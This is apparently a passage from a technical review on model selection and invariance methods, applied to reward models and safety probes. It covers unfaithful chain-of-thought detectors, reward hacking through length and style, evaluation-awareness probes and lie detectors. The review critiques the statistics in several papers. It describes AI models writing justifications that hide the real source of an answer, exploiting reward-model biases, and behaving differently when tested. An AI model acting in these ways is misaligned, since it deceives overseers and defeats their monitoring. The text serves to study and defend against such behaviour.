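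When both methods use test-domain validation, ERM still averages about 1.8 points higher than IRM across the six datasets other than Colored MNIST. Poor model selection therefore does not explain IRM's weaker results on natural images.

### When luck looks like progress

Suppose a new method and ERM are equally good, and the test accuracy of each trained model varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. If researchers try 20 settings of the new method and report the best test score, they can expect that score to be 1.87 points above average. If they try only 5 settings of ERM, they can expect its best score to be about 1.16 points above average. The new method then appears to lead by 0.7 points because researchers tried more settings of it.

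Searching equally for both methods removes this bias but not the random variation. The gap between the best of 20 and the best of another 20 has a standard deviation of about 0.74 points. Averaging three complete repetitions reduces this to 0.43, still more than CORAL's 0.2-point lead over ERM in DomainBed.

Researchers often choose the settings once and then rerun only the chosen model with new seeds, so their error bars leave out the variation that comes from the search for settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included this variation by repeating the whole study three times, and it was sometimes very large. On one domain of Rotated MNIST, DANN scored 98.8% under test-domain validation but 78.1% under leave-one-domain-out validation, where the standard error was 16.5 points. Two repetitions above 90% and one below 50% could produce that average and standard error.

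Comparing scores from different selection rules can also create a false gain. IRM scores 70.2% on Colored MNIST under test-domain validation, 18 points above ERM's 52.0% under training-domain validation, but 6.5 of those points come from using test-domain validation only for IRM.

One compromise is to reserve a separate domain for selection. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, did this on NICO, which contains photographs of objects in different contexts. IRM scored 73.3% and ERM 72.1%, with reported uncertainties of 2.1 and 1.6 points, so IRM's lead could easily be due to chance. Their method, which trains on images altered by one shared disturbance per domain, scored 72.6%. They report its test accuracy for nine ranges of its two main settings, with results from 64.6% to 72.6%.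 Their main comparison uses the score from the best range, the only one that beats ERM.

### A monitor trained for invariance

The closest test of these methods on a monitor is by Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026). In *SIFT*, they studied detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning actually produced its answer. The reasoning is unfaithful if, for example, the model took the answer from a hint and then wrote a justification that never mentions the hint. Their detector, also called SIFT, reads how the model's activations change between layers and between reasoning steps. They trained it with the IRMv1 penalty and a DANN-style adversary, using different kinds of harmless change, such as paraphrase and translation, as the environments. The data were 14,996 reasoning traces built from 750 problems.

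Mohammad and colleagues' main score combines stability on label-preserving pairs with sensitivity on label-changing pairs. SIFT scored 0.72. The best rival, an "instance-level" detector, scored 0.67. It is a small network that uses features of the model's behavior and activations. SIFT's lead of 0.05 fell short of the 0.10 target they had set before the experiment. Averaging the predictions of several copies of the rival raised its score to 0.71.

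The paper describes this ensemble sometimes as four detectors and sometimes as four seeds of any one detector. The results table shows that it was four seeds of the instance-level detector. Three other detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.70 when ensembled, and SIFT scored 0.76 with four seeds. SIFT leads the instance-level detector by 0.05 when both use one seed or both use four, and by 0.01 when SIFT uses one and the instance-level detector uses four.

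#### How much of the instability came from seeds

According to the paper's abstract, random seeds account for over 80% of the detectors' instability, but its tables support this for only one detector, which relies on how stable the model's attention is. That detector's verdict changed on 28.2% of label-preserving pairs, and Mohammad and colleagues attribute 23.2 of those percentage points, or 82%, to seeds. The share is 30% for the other four detectors compared with SIFT, and 27% for SIFT itself.

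Even these shares are uncertain. To add the two sources of instability, Mohammad and colleagues rely on an estimate that only 0.03% of traces change verdict for both reasons. If the two were independent, the overlap for the attention-based detector would be 0.232 · 0.050 = 1.2%. It should be even higher, since either a new seed or a paraphrase can easily change the verdict on a trace near the decision threshold.

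A more useful experiment changed one thing at a time, with every detector classifying 70% of traces. Averaging four seeds added 0.04 to the score, the invariance penalties added 0.02 to 0.03, and SIFT's architecture added 0.01. Averaging was therefore more effective than the penalties, and it is much simpler. However, four copies of the instance-level detector run one after another would be slower than SIFT, since each copy takes 67 milliseconds per trace and SIFT takes 156.

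#### Abstention and the missing half

SIFT can abstain, and it did so on 51% of traces. Those traces were longer on average (412 tokens versus 287) and more often translated (38% versus 12%). SIFT therefore avoided many of the shifts the test was meant to measure, while the other methods had to classify every trace.

When SIFT and the instance-level detector both judged 70% of traces, SIFT scored 0.64 and the detector scored 0.62, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.21). The introduction describes this as a comparison with the ensemble, but the appendix describes it as a comparison with the single detector. The one-change-at-a-time experiment supports the appendix, because the single detector scored 0.62 there and the ensemble scored 0.66. The result does not prove that the detectors are equally good, since a quarter of the data contains only about 188 independent problems.

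The headline scores also don't follow from the paper's formula, which multiplies the combined score by the share of traces judged. With the reported rates, SIFT should score

0.49 · (2 · 0.90 · 0.76) / (0.90 + 0.76) = 0.40

The same formula gives 0.73 for the single instance-level detector. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on how heavily abstention counts, and the published figures of 0.72 and 0.67 are not reliable evidence for either.

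The results on new conditions are easier to interpret. They are reported as AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random faithful trace above a random unfaithful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table compares SIFT with a simple probe, which is a logistic regression on the final layer's average activations.

| Detector | Familiar data | New subject area | New language model | New language |
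|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Mohammad and colleagues emphasize that SIFT loses the least accuracy under a shift. Its largest drop is 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the probe. But more than half of that difference comes from SIFT's lower accuracy on familiar data, and under the new conditions it leads by at most 0.03. Its large gains in stability were on paraphrases and other kinds of change that were also used as training environments.

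### What to hold out and what to tune on

A reward-model team that holds out a random tenth of its comparisons is using training-domain validation. If longer answers win 60% of the training comparisons, they also win about 60% of the held-out ones, so a length bonus raises a model's validation score. The held-out comparisons can reveal overfitting, but not which candidate model relies on length.

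The validation set therefore needs examples in which the shortcut fails. The two-bit problem shows how many. If a share q of the validation examples comes from the reversed domain and the rest from the training domains, the color rule is right on

0.85 · (1 − q) + 0.10 · q = 0.85 − 0.75q

of them. The digit rule is right on 75%, so it wins only when q exceeds 13.3%. Adding a few adversarial examples to a large validation set would not change the choice. A team can avoid this problem by scoring the reversed examples separately and selecting on the worst score, which is consistent with the finding of Idrissi and colleagues that group labels help most in choosing among models.

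The selection score must also include label-changing pairs, because stability alone favors models that hardly respond to anything. A reasonable division of the data would be:

| Data | Purpose | Reward model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out examples | Detect overfitting | New comparisons from the same sources | New requests in familiar templates |
| Constructed shift | Choose λ, layer, checkpoint and threshold | Short correct answers against padded wrong ones | Harmless requests in jailbreak templates |
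| A different shift, used once | Estimate performance | Responses from a model trained against the reward model | Templates, languages and sources not used before |

The last set must differ in kind from the second, because a set used for tuning can no longer serve as a test. Suppose a team compares 20 candidates on 400 constructed pairs, and all of them have a true accuracy of 75%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the top-scoring candidate will look about 4 points better than it is. The inflation is smaller when the candidates make the same mistakes, but the team still can't report the winning score as an estimate of performance.

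All versions of a text belong in the same data split. If a request is in the training set and its paraphrase is in the validation set, a probe can score well on validation by recognizing the request. The number of original texts also limits how much a test can establish. SIFT's 14,996 traces, for example, come from 750 problems.

Repeating the whole selection takes little compute for linear probes. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the starting weights don't matter, and chance affects the result only through the data split and the choice of layer. Reward models take much more compute to retrain. A team with enough compute for only three runs learns more by repeating the full procedure on its two best methods than by trying three more penalty weights once each.

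### Shifts that developers can build and shifts they cannot foresee

Text is easy to rewrite, so alignment researchers can create the equivalent of the reversed color domain before deployment and use it to choose a model. People who build tumor detectors lack this advantage, because a hospital can't produce slides from a laboratory that doesn't exist yet.

But they can build only the shifts they think of. A team that screens out reward models that favor length or formatting may still choose one that favors a confident tone, because nothing in its validation set penalizes that. People who try to evade a monitor will also look for wording its developers did not test.

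With reward models, the responses that matter most come from reinforcement learning against the selected model, so they don't exist until after the choice. A team could imitate test-domain validation by running a short round of reinforcement learning against each candidate and having careful graders judge the results. Each query would require a training run and a round of grading, so even DomainBed's limit of 20 queries might be too many.

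## Reward models trained to ignore length, style and tone

A team that suspects a reward model of favoring long or polished answers can penalize the model for relying on those attributes, re-pair the training responses so that the attributes no longer predict which answer is preferred, or write new pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. Each approach has beaten ordinary reward models on some tests, but few researchers have compared them with simpler remedies, such as the balanced data that worked well on images.

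### Penalizing dependence on named attributes

Ye and colleagues developed PRISM, which adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. They first measure several attributes Φⱼ of every response. Simple rules count its characters and the variety of its words, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) from 0 to 10. Training then minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σⱼ corr(r, Φⱼ)²

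K measures how similar the two responses are in these attributes, from close to 0 if they differ widely to close to 1 if they are nearly the same. Subtracting λ₁K makes the chosen response's lead look smaller when the two responses are alike, so these comparisons influence training more. They are useful because the listed attributes cannot explain why one response won. But λ₁ never exceeded 0.1 in the experiments, which limits the increase in influence to about 11% (a factor of e^0.1).

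The second term penalizes the correlation between the reward and each attribute across a batch of responses. Because this penalty is squared, it has almost no slope near zero, so it shrinks a bias without eliminating it. In the earlier example, the longer answer won 60 of 100 comparisons and ERM learned a length bonus b of 0.405. If we add a penalty of c · b² to the loss, the best bonus is about 0.1/(0.25 + 2c), which is 0.044 for c = 1 and 0.005 for c = 10.

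Ye and colleagues' choice of attributes is also questionable, because the features they extract include creativity and helpfulness. If the correlation penalty covers helpfulness, it discourages the reward model from scoring helpful answers higher.

Ye and colleagues trained PRISM from Llama-3 8B, an open-weight language model, on a mixture of eight public preference datasets, without tuning the two penalty weights. PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a benchmark of good and bad responses in four categories. The paper reports 83.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on the same language model, but that model's four category scores average 84.7%, so PRISM's lead is 3.1 points. Language models trained with PRISM also had higher win rates than those trained with an ordinary reward model, RRM (described below) or ODIN, a method that learns separate scores for length and quality.

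#### Matching rewards across groups of responses

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by length or another attribute and add an MMD penalty on the differences between the bins' reward distributions. They test the two versions that Veitch and colleagues proposed: a marginal penalty, applied to all responses together, and a conditional penalty, applied separately to chosen and rejected responses. All their experiments use Llama-3 8B and include reinforcement learning against the reward model.

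In one experiment, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response 80% of the time and in front of the rejected one 20% of the time. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The improvement is large, but the experiment measures reliance on a phrase rather than harmful flattery, because the user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer. The data would also be easy to balance. Discarding three quarters of the comparisons in which the chosen response has the phrase would remove the correlation and leave 40% of the data, but Wang and colleagues do not report trying this.

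Another experiment used reviews in which every positive example in training mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table shows accuracy (%) on test reviews that mention a concept, averaged over three concepts per dataset.

| Reward model | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 |
| Marginal penalty | 97.7 | 88.0 | 65.3 |
| Conditional penalty | 98.6 | 57.6 | 82.4 |

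The conditional penalty gave the smallest bias on all three IMDB concepts, but its accuracy was not far above chance. Sentiment shapes the text in all three datasets, so the conditional penalty should be the right one for each, according to Veitch and colleagues' reasoning. Its low accuracy on IMDB may come from poor tuning or the loss of useful information. Without a test set free of the bias, developers could easily choose the wrong version of the penalty.

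For length, Wang and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty, across many penalty strengths and reinforcement learning settings. Both versions of their method generally had higher win rates. Few other comparisons in this literature test a simple remedy at more than one setting.

### Re-pairing answers and prompts

A good answer to one prompt is usually useless as an answer to another, but it keeps its length, formatting and tone. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, use this to create training data without listing any attributes. For each comparison, they borrow the chosen and rejected responses of two other prompts picked at random. The original prompt now has two responses of its own and four borrowed ones, which they label by two rules:

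- A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one. This gives 2 · 4 = 8 new comparisons.
- Two borrowed responses tie. This gives 6 more.

A response that won its original comparison now also loses to answers written for other prompts, so its style no longer predicts that it wins. Liu and colleagues started with about 700,000 comparisons, generated new ones, and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. They trained Gemma-2-9b-it, an open-weight model from Google, on the combined 2.4 million examples.

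The RewardBench score rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from a category of difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. But accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

They then used the reward models in two ways. Best-of-N samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. They formed each pair from the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of five. The table shows length-adjusted win rates (%) against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

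| Use of the reward model | Ordinary | RRM | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9 | 47.7 | – |
| Best of 64 | 40.5 | 62.8 | – |
| DPO | 33.5 | 52.5 | 48.3 |

After DPO, answers averaged 1,723 characters with RRM, 2,416 with the ordinary reward model and 1,559 with ODIN. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, ODIN scored 8.39 out of 10 and RRM 8.31. RRM is therefore competitive with ODIN, which specifically targets length, although RRM can be trained without specifying length in advance.

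The reason it works is less clear. Liu and colleagues argue that the new labels remove any effect of presentation on preference. But a reward model can fit all the labels and still favor the longer of two answers written for the prompt, as long as it favors an answer written for the prompt over a borrowed one and scores two borrowed answers equally. It would then keep its length bias in the comparisons that matter. A network may not learn such a specific rule, but the data do not prevent it.

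The ties should matter most for reducing the bias, because a model can get the other new comparisons right by checking relevance alone. Yet removing them lowered the DPO win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7% and slightly raised the MT-Bench score, to 8.44. The benefit may come from closer attention to the prompt, better-balanced lengths or having more than three times as many examples. Liu and colleagues did not train an ordinary reward model on length-balanced data, which would have helped separate these explanations.

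### Constructed pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes a method called Crome that combines the two kinds of pairs a reward model needs:

1. **Choose what matters.** A language model lists the qualities a good answer should have, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. **Write label-changing pairs.** The language model makes a good answer worse in one of these qualities, or a poor answer better, and tries to keep everything else the same. For example, it might change the boiling point of water in a correct answer from 100 °C to 90 °C. The better version becomes the chosen response.
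3. **Create ties.** Two answers, original or rewritten, appear together under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so they should get equal scores.
4. **Filter and train.** Crome keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain, and adds them to the original data.

For a tie between responses A and B with a score difference m = r(A) − r(B), the loss is

−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

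At m = 0, this is 0.693, its lowest possible value. At m = 2, it is the average of 0.127 and 2.127, or 1.127, so training pushes the two scores together. (The paper's printed formula for the full loss subtracts the tie loss instead of adding it, which would push the scores apart. This is presumably a misprint.)

The Crome paper used UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with Gemini 2.0 Flash writing the new answers. It trained three base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For a Gemma-2-9B-IT reward model that reads both responses together, RewardBench scores were 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. The gain over RRM came mainly from safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). On Qwen2.5-7B, Crome beat RRM by only 1.1 points and did worse on difficult chat comparisons.

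Some of this gain may come from Gemini's factual knowledge, since training on its rewrites also gives the reward model information about which claims are false. When the researchers replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, Crome scored 85.2% and still beat RRM by 2.6 points, so the method doesn't depend entirely on Gemini. A fairer baseline would add the same number of ordinary comparisons labeled by the same language model.

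All the versions trained with ties were more robust than one trained only on label-changing pairs. Ties under unrelated questions gave the highest RewardBench score. The ties that did best on reworded inputs were made by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its original style. Both answers in these ties are relevant to the question, so they also close the loophole left by the unrelated questions.

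### Ties chosen for their effect

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding ties to ordinary preference training as a standalone remedy, and proves that this reduces reliance on spurious features in a simplified model. Each tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in presentation, with the winner chosen at random. With random winners, the ordinary loss equals the tie loss above on average, so training needs no new loss function.

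The effect depends on how much the tied responses differ in length. Suppose ties make up 30% of the training data in the 60:40 example. If the tied responses differ in length as much as the responses in ordinary comparisons do, the best length bonus falls from 0.405 to 0.28. If they differ three times as much and the bonus is proportional to the difference, the best bonus per unit of length falls to 0.083.

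In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues derive how hard each tie pushes against the bias. If d is the difference in spurious features and m the difference in the scores, the gradient is proportional to

tanh(m/2) · d

If the model already scores the two responses in a tie equally, m = 0 and training on that tie doesn't change the model. They therefore recommend choosing the ties with the largest score differences, which only requires running the model on each candidate tie.

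They tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommends one of two hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age correlate with quality in training. In the other, safe responses usually contain more emojis in training. Both correlations reverse in the test. With 500 ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1% when they selected ties by score difference and 74.6% when they chose them at random. Accuracy on the emoji task was 68.4% and 59.3%, respectively.

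The selection rule could fail on natural text. If a rewrite accidentally makes a good answer wrong, a competent reward model will give the two versions very different scores, and the rule will select the pair as an especially useful tie. Training would then teach the model to ignore the error. If 5% of 10,000 candidate ties were faulty and had the largest score differences, selecting the top 500 would return only faulty pairs. The hotel task avoids this problem because the researchers know exactly which details determine quality. The filters in RRM and Crome carry a similar risk because they favor examples where an existing reward model disagrees with the new label, although Crome verifies its pairs first.

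### Why pairs can replace environments

A linear method needs more environments than there are presentation features to rule out. Constructed pairs avoid this requirement because each pair varies presentation differently, so a few thousand can cover hundreds of directions.

Recall the earlier example in which formatting and confident tone looked unstable separately, but their sum s looked invariant in two environments. Suppose a reward model scores answers by

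2 · correctness + 4.24 · s

Turning a paragraph into a list might raise formatting by 1 and leave correctness unchanged. The two versions should tie, but the list scores 4.24/√2 = 3.0 higher, and the tie loss penalizes that difference. No third environment is needed, because the pair directly shows that formatting affects the score.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* shows how close the two approaches can be. The researchers built their own environments for the IRM experiments by varying the strength of each spurious correlation. Anyone with that much control over the data could also balance it or write pairs.

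The Crome paper includes a theorem to explain why its pairs scale well. Under ideal conditions, the error in the learned reward contains the term

√(log(k + l) / m)

where k is the number of relevant qualities, l the number of spurious attributes and m the number of pairs. Increasing l from 100 to 10,000 raises this term by only about 40% if k is small. Like the identifiability theorems for preference data, this result needs strong assumptions. One is that editing a relevant quality never changes the presentation, but making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer.

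Pairs also cannot teach a reward model to ignore an attribute that never varies within them. If every rewrite keeps the same confident tone, the model can score both answers in each tied pair equally and still reward confidence. Borrowed answers cover more attributes because they differ in many ways at once, including ways nobody has listed. This gives RRM and Crome an advantage over PRISM, which only penalizes the attributes it measures.

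### Rewrites that change too much

A language model asked to change one attribute of a text often changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when asked to change something else. If a developer compares the reward model's scores for the original and the rewrite, the reward for better spelling looks like a reward for the intended change.

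Their solution is to rewrite each text twice. Suppose we want to know how an attribute W, such as length, affects the reward. For a response that has the attribute, the method works as follows:

1. Rewrite the response to remove W.
2. Rewrite the result to restore W.
3. Subtract the reward of the first rewrite from the reward of the second.

Both texts have now passed through the rewriter, so side effects such as corrected typos affect both and cancel out. The original is only the starting point for the rewrites.

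Reber and colleagues compared single and double rewrites by measuring the effect of whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these had a reward of −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, had a reward of −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also had a reward of −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an apparent effect of −7.6 + 5.6 = −2.0, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero as they added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted away from zero.

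The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to that of the other attributes. The first assumption can easily fail for length. If the rewriter always adds useful facts when it lengthens an answer and drops facts when it shortens one, the longer of the two rewrites will contain more information, and the method will count the value of that information as an effect of length.

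RATE estimated a much smaller effect of length on the scores of several leading reward models of the time than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One of the models, designed to reduce length bias, had improved less than it appeared to in the simple comparison, and it may also have begun to penalize complexity.

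These results don't show that length bias is harmless, because experiments by Singhal and colleagues suggest that training can amplify a small effect. Also, RATE reports an average effect, which can be near zero if the reward model favors length in some answers and penalizes it in others.

RATE measures reward models, but developers could adapt it for training. If they label an original and its rewrite as a tie, the reward model may learn to ignore everything that distinguishes human text from the rewriter's text. Labeling the first and second rewrites as a tie instead would avoid this.

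### Benchmarks that separate style from substance

Average accuracy on RewardBench does not show whether a reward model relies on style. RM-Bench is better suited to testing this because it pairs correct and incorrect responses in different styles. The table shows the accuracy (%) that Ye and colleagues report for PRISM and two other reward models, all built on Llama-3.1 8B.

| Reward model | Correct response has richer style | Same style | Incorrect response has richer style | Gap |
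|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 43.7 |
| Skywork-Reward | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| URM | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 31.0 |

PRISM has the highest overall average of the 13 models compared. But it scores below chance when the incorrect response has the richer style, and five of the other models score higher in that condition. Its gap between the easiest and hardest conditions is larger than that of eight of the other 12.

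Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's rewards on RM-Bench have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Both findings can be true, because PRISM's list of attributes does not include formatting such as headings and bold type, and because a correlation over all responses can be zero even if style affects which of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher reward. A correlation near zero is weak evidence of invariance, as is CausalRM's flat length curve.

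The size of PRISM's lead is also uncertain. Its scores average 73.1% across the four subject areas and 71.3% across the three style conditions, while its published overall score is 71.0%. For the other twelve models, the two averages agree almost exactly, so at least one of PRISM's numbers must be wrong.

reWordBench instead measures how much accuracy falls under changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrases or irrelevant comments in code. The benchmark's creators had not released it, so the Crome researchers reproduced it after corresponding with them. The table shows accuracy (%) for the version of Crome with Gemma-3-27B as the rewriter.

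| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2 | 67.9 | 17.3 |

RRM's lead over ordinary training grows from 1.9 points to 4.7 on the transformed texts, which is evidence that RRM is more stable. Crome's lead over RRM grows only from 2.6 to 3.2, so most of its advantage on this test comes from generally higher accuracy. All three models still lose at least 17 points when the wording changes.

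A newer benchmark, RewardHackBench, comes from *HARVE* (2026). It contains 1,203 pairs of a good response and a matched one that exploits a weakness of reward models, covering 13 patterns. Eight reward models all had severe failures on particular subcategories. The same paper proposes a repair that changes only the final layer. From a small set of pairs, it finds directions u₁, …, uₖ in the model's activations that correspond to the exploits, and removes them from the final layer's weights w. For perpendicular directions of length 1, this is

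w_new = w − Σ (w·uᵢ) uᵢ

The new score no longer changes along these directions. *HARVE* reports better robustness than fine-tuning and little loss of general accuracy. The repair resembles last-layer retraining and has a similar limit. If a direction carries information about both confident tone and correctness, removing it discards the information about both.

### The comparisons that are missing

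None of these methods has had a test like DomainBed, in which researchers tune every method equally and run them all on the same data. The table shows what the main experiments compared each method with.

| Method | Ordinary reward model | Length-specific method | Balanced data | Ensemble | IRM or Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | ODIN | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues' penalty | Yes | Length penalty | No | No | No |
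| RRM | Yes | ODIN | No | No | No |
| Crome | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The experiments in *Selective Tie Learning* mainly compare ways of choosing ties, so they do not fill these gaps. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does include ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. Its own method searches for responses that fool a reward model and adds them to the training data. The paper reports that this makes reward models harder to exploit, and that RRM's re-pairing also works.

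The ordinary baselines vary in quality too. Liu and colleagues chose their hyperparameters with a grid search and used the same recipe for both reward models, so their baseline is reasonably fair. But PRISM's RewardBench comparison includes models that differ in base model and training data. There, the ordinary model built on Llama-3 8B scores 84.7% once we average its categories correctly, slightly more than RRM's 84.2% on Gemma-2-9b-it. As with images, the choice of pretrained model can matter as much as the method.

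The most important missing comparison is with balanced data. Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing matched specialized methods on images, and length is easy to record. In the 60:40 example, balancing by length keeps 80% of the data. PRISM uses simple rules and GPT-4o to get the kind of labels that IRM and Group DRO need, although Ye and colleagues consider such labels hard to obtain. The same labels could define the groups for Group DRO or for balancing, so a direct comparison would have needed little extra data.

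### How optimization magnifies a small bias

A reward model has a harder task than an image classifier in domain generalization, whose test images do not change in response to it. If the reward still depends on length, style or tone, reinforcement learning can exploit that dependence and push those features far beyond their range in the original data.

To see how much this matters, suppose a reward model's score is

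quality + 0.05 · presentation

with both features measured in standard deviations of a language model's usual responses. If they are independent and normally distributed, the presentation term reverses the ranking of only arctan(0.05)/π = 1.6% of random pairs. A benchmark made from such responses would hardly detect it.

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. If training raises average quality by x and average presentation by z without changing their spread, the KL divergence is (x² + z²)/2, and the best choice is x = 1/β and z = 0.05/β. Suppose quality can rise by at most 1 and excessive presentation makes answers worse, so that their true value is x − 0.1z².

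| β | Quality gain x | Presentation gain z | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 1.25 | −1.50 |

At first, optimization improves the answers. Once quality reaches its limit, only presentation can raise the score further, so the reward keeps rising while the true value collapses. This is called *over-optimization*. Reducing the leftover bonus from 0.05 to 0.005 postpones the collapse to β = 0.001 but doesn't prevent it.

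Best-of-N selection can amplify a bias even without training. Suppose 5% of a language model's responses begin with a stock phrase and the reward model always scores those responses highest. The selected response then has the phrase with probability 1 − 0.95^N, which is 34% for N = 8 and 96% for N = 64. In a similar experiment, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in training, then inserted it at random into candidate answers. The ordinary reward model selected answers with the phrase more often than RRM did.

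Their main results also show how a bias wastes optimization. Going from the best of 8 responses to the best of 64 raised the ordinary reward model's unadjusted win rate by 7.5 points but its length-adjusted win rate by only 3.7. With RRM, the unadjusted rate rose by 9.8 points and the length-adjusted rate by 15.1. Selection was never strong enough to make answers worse with either model, so the experiment doesn't show how much optimization RRM can withstand.

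Crome selected better responses than the ordinary reward model, but its advantage did not grow with more optimization. When GPT-4 compared the responses that the two models selected from N candidates, Crome's win rate rose from 28.1% at N = 4 to 44.8% at N = 32. The ordinary model's win rate also rose, from 13.9% to 21.9%, because there were fewer ties. Excluding ties, Crome won 67% of the comparisons at both values of N. The evidence is also limited because the main experiments did not include reinforcement learning against Crome, which can change a language model's outputs much more than choosing among 32 responses.

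Training statistics may not reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied DPO on preference data from a single pair of models. One model wrote all the preferred responses and the other wrote all the rejected ones, so any habit that distinguished the two models also predicted which response was preferred. The trained model separated preferred from rejected responses more accurately and by a wider margin as training went on, but its performance did not improve to match. The paper argues that responses from a larger and more varied set of models make such shortcuts less likely.

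*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* cites several earlier studies in which ensembles slowed the exploitation of reward models but did not prevent it. One reason is that an ensemble helps only against errors that differ between its members. In the 60:40 example, reward models trained on the same comparisons all learn a length bonus of about 0.405, so averaging their scores leaves it in place.

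Developers can respond by writing new pairs as training proceeds. They can periodically collect the highest-scoring responses, have careful graders judge them without seeing the rewards, and write pairs for any shortcut the graders find. These pairs would cover the range that training has reached, such as answers five standard deviations longer than usual, where the original preference data contain almost no examples.

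## Probes and monitors tested against changes of wording and format

Training a linear probe on balanced data, like other last-layer retraining, can correct a reliance on format only if the activations also contain the property of interest and the data separate that property from format. Several studies from 2026 show that probe training data often do not separate the two.

### Recognizing a test by its layout

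A language model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. To look for this ability, known as evaluation awareness, researchers train probes to distinguish a model's activations on test prompts from those on ordinary requests. A probe that succeeds may be detecting a representation of being tested, or just a representation of multiple-choice layout.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the two using the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four sets of prompts. The first two sets were the usual ones, questions from standard benchmarks and requests people had sent to a chatbot. The third contained user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The fourth, meant as test material without a benchmark layout, contained opening lines from the dialogue-reasoning benchmark MuTual. Devbunova trained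 an ordinary probe on the first two sets, matched for length, and a "paired" probe on all four, where format alone could not separate the labels. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Intended label | Ordinary probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| User requests | Deployment | 0.0 | 0.0 |
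| User requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the ordinary probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

It is less clear what the paired probe learned. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could do well by recognizing the sources. The MuTual result suggests that it did, because the probe classified every MuTual line as evaluation, even though a single line of dialogue may contain nothing that marks it as a test. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts.

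A check on new sources strengthens this doubt. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from the test collections AdvBench and HarmBench. The paired probe should recognize test prompts that lack a benchmark layout, but it classified none of these requests as evaluation. A real user could send the same requests, so the text alone may not show whether they are tests. Still, the drop from 94.5% to 7.2% shows only that balanced data removed a known shortcut, not that the probe detects evaluation.

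### Lie detectors under role-play

Probes for lying can learn more shortcuts. A true answer is usually also the language model's most probable answer and the one it was instructed to give, so a probe can learn to detect either of these properties instead of truth.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses to find out what existing probes had learned. Three language models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as one of 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

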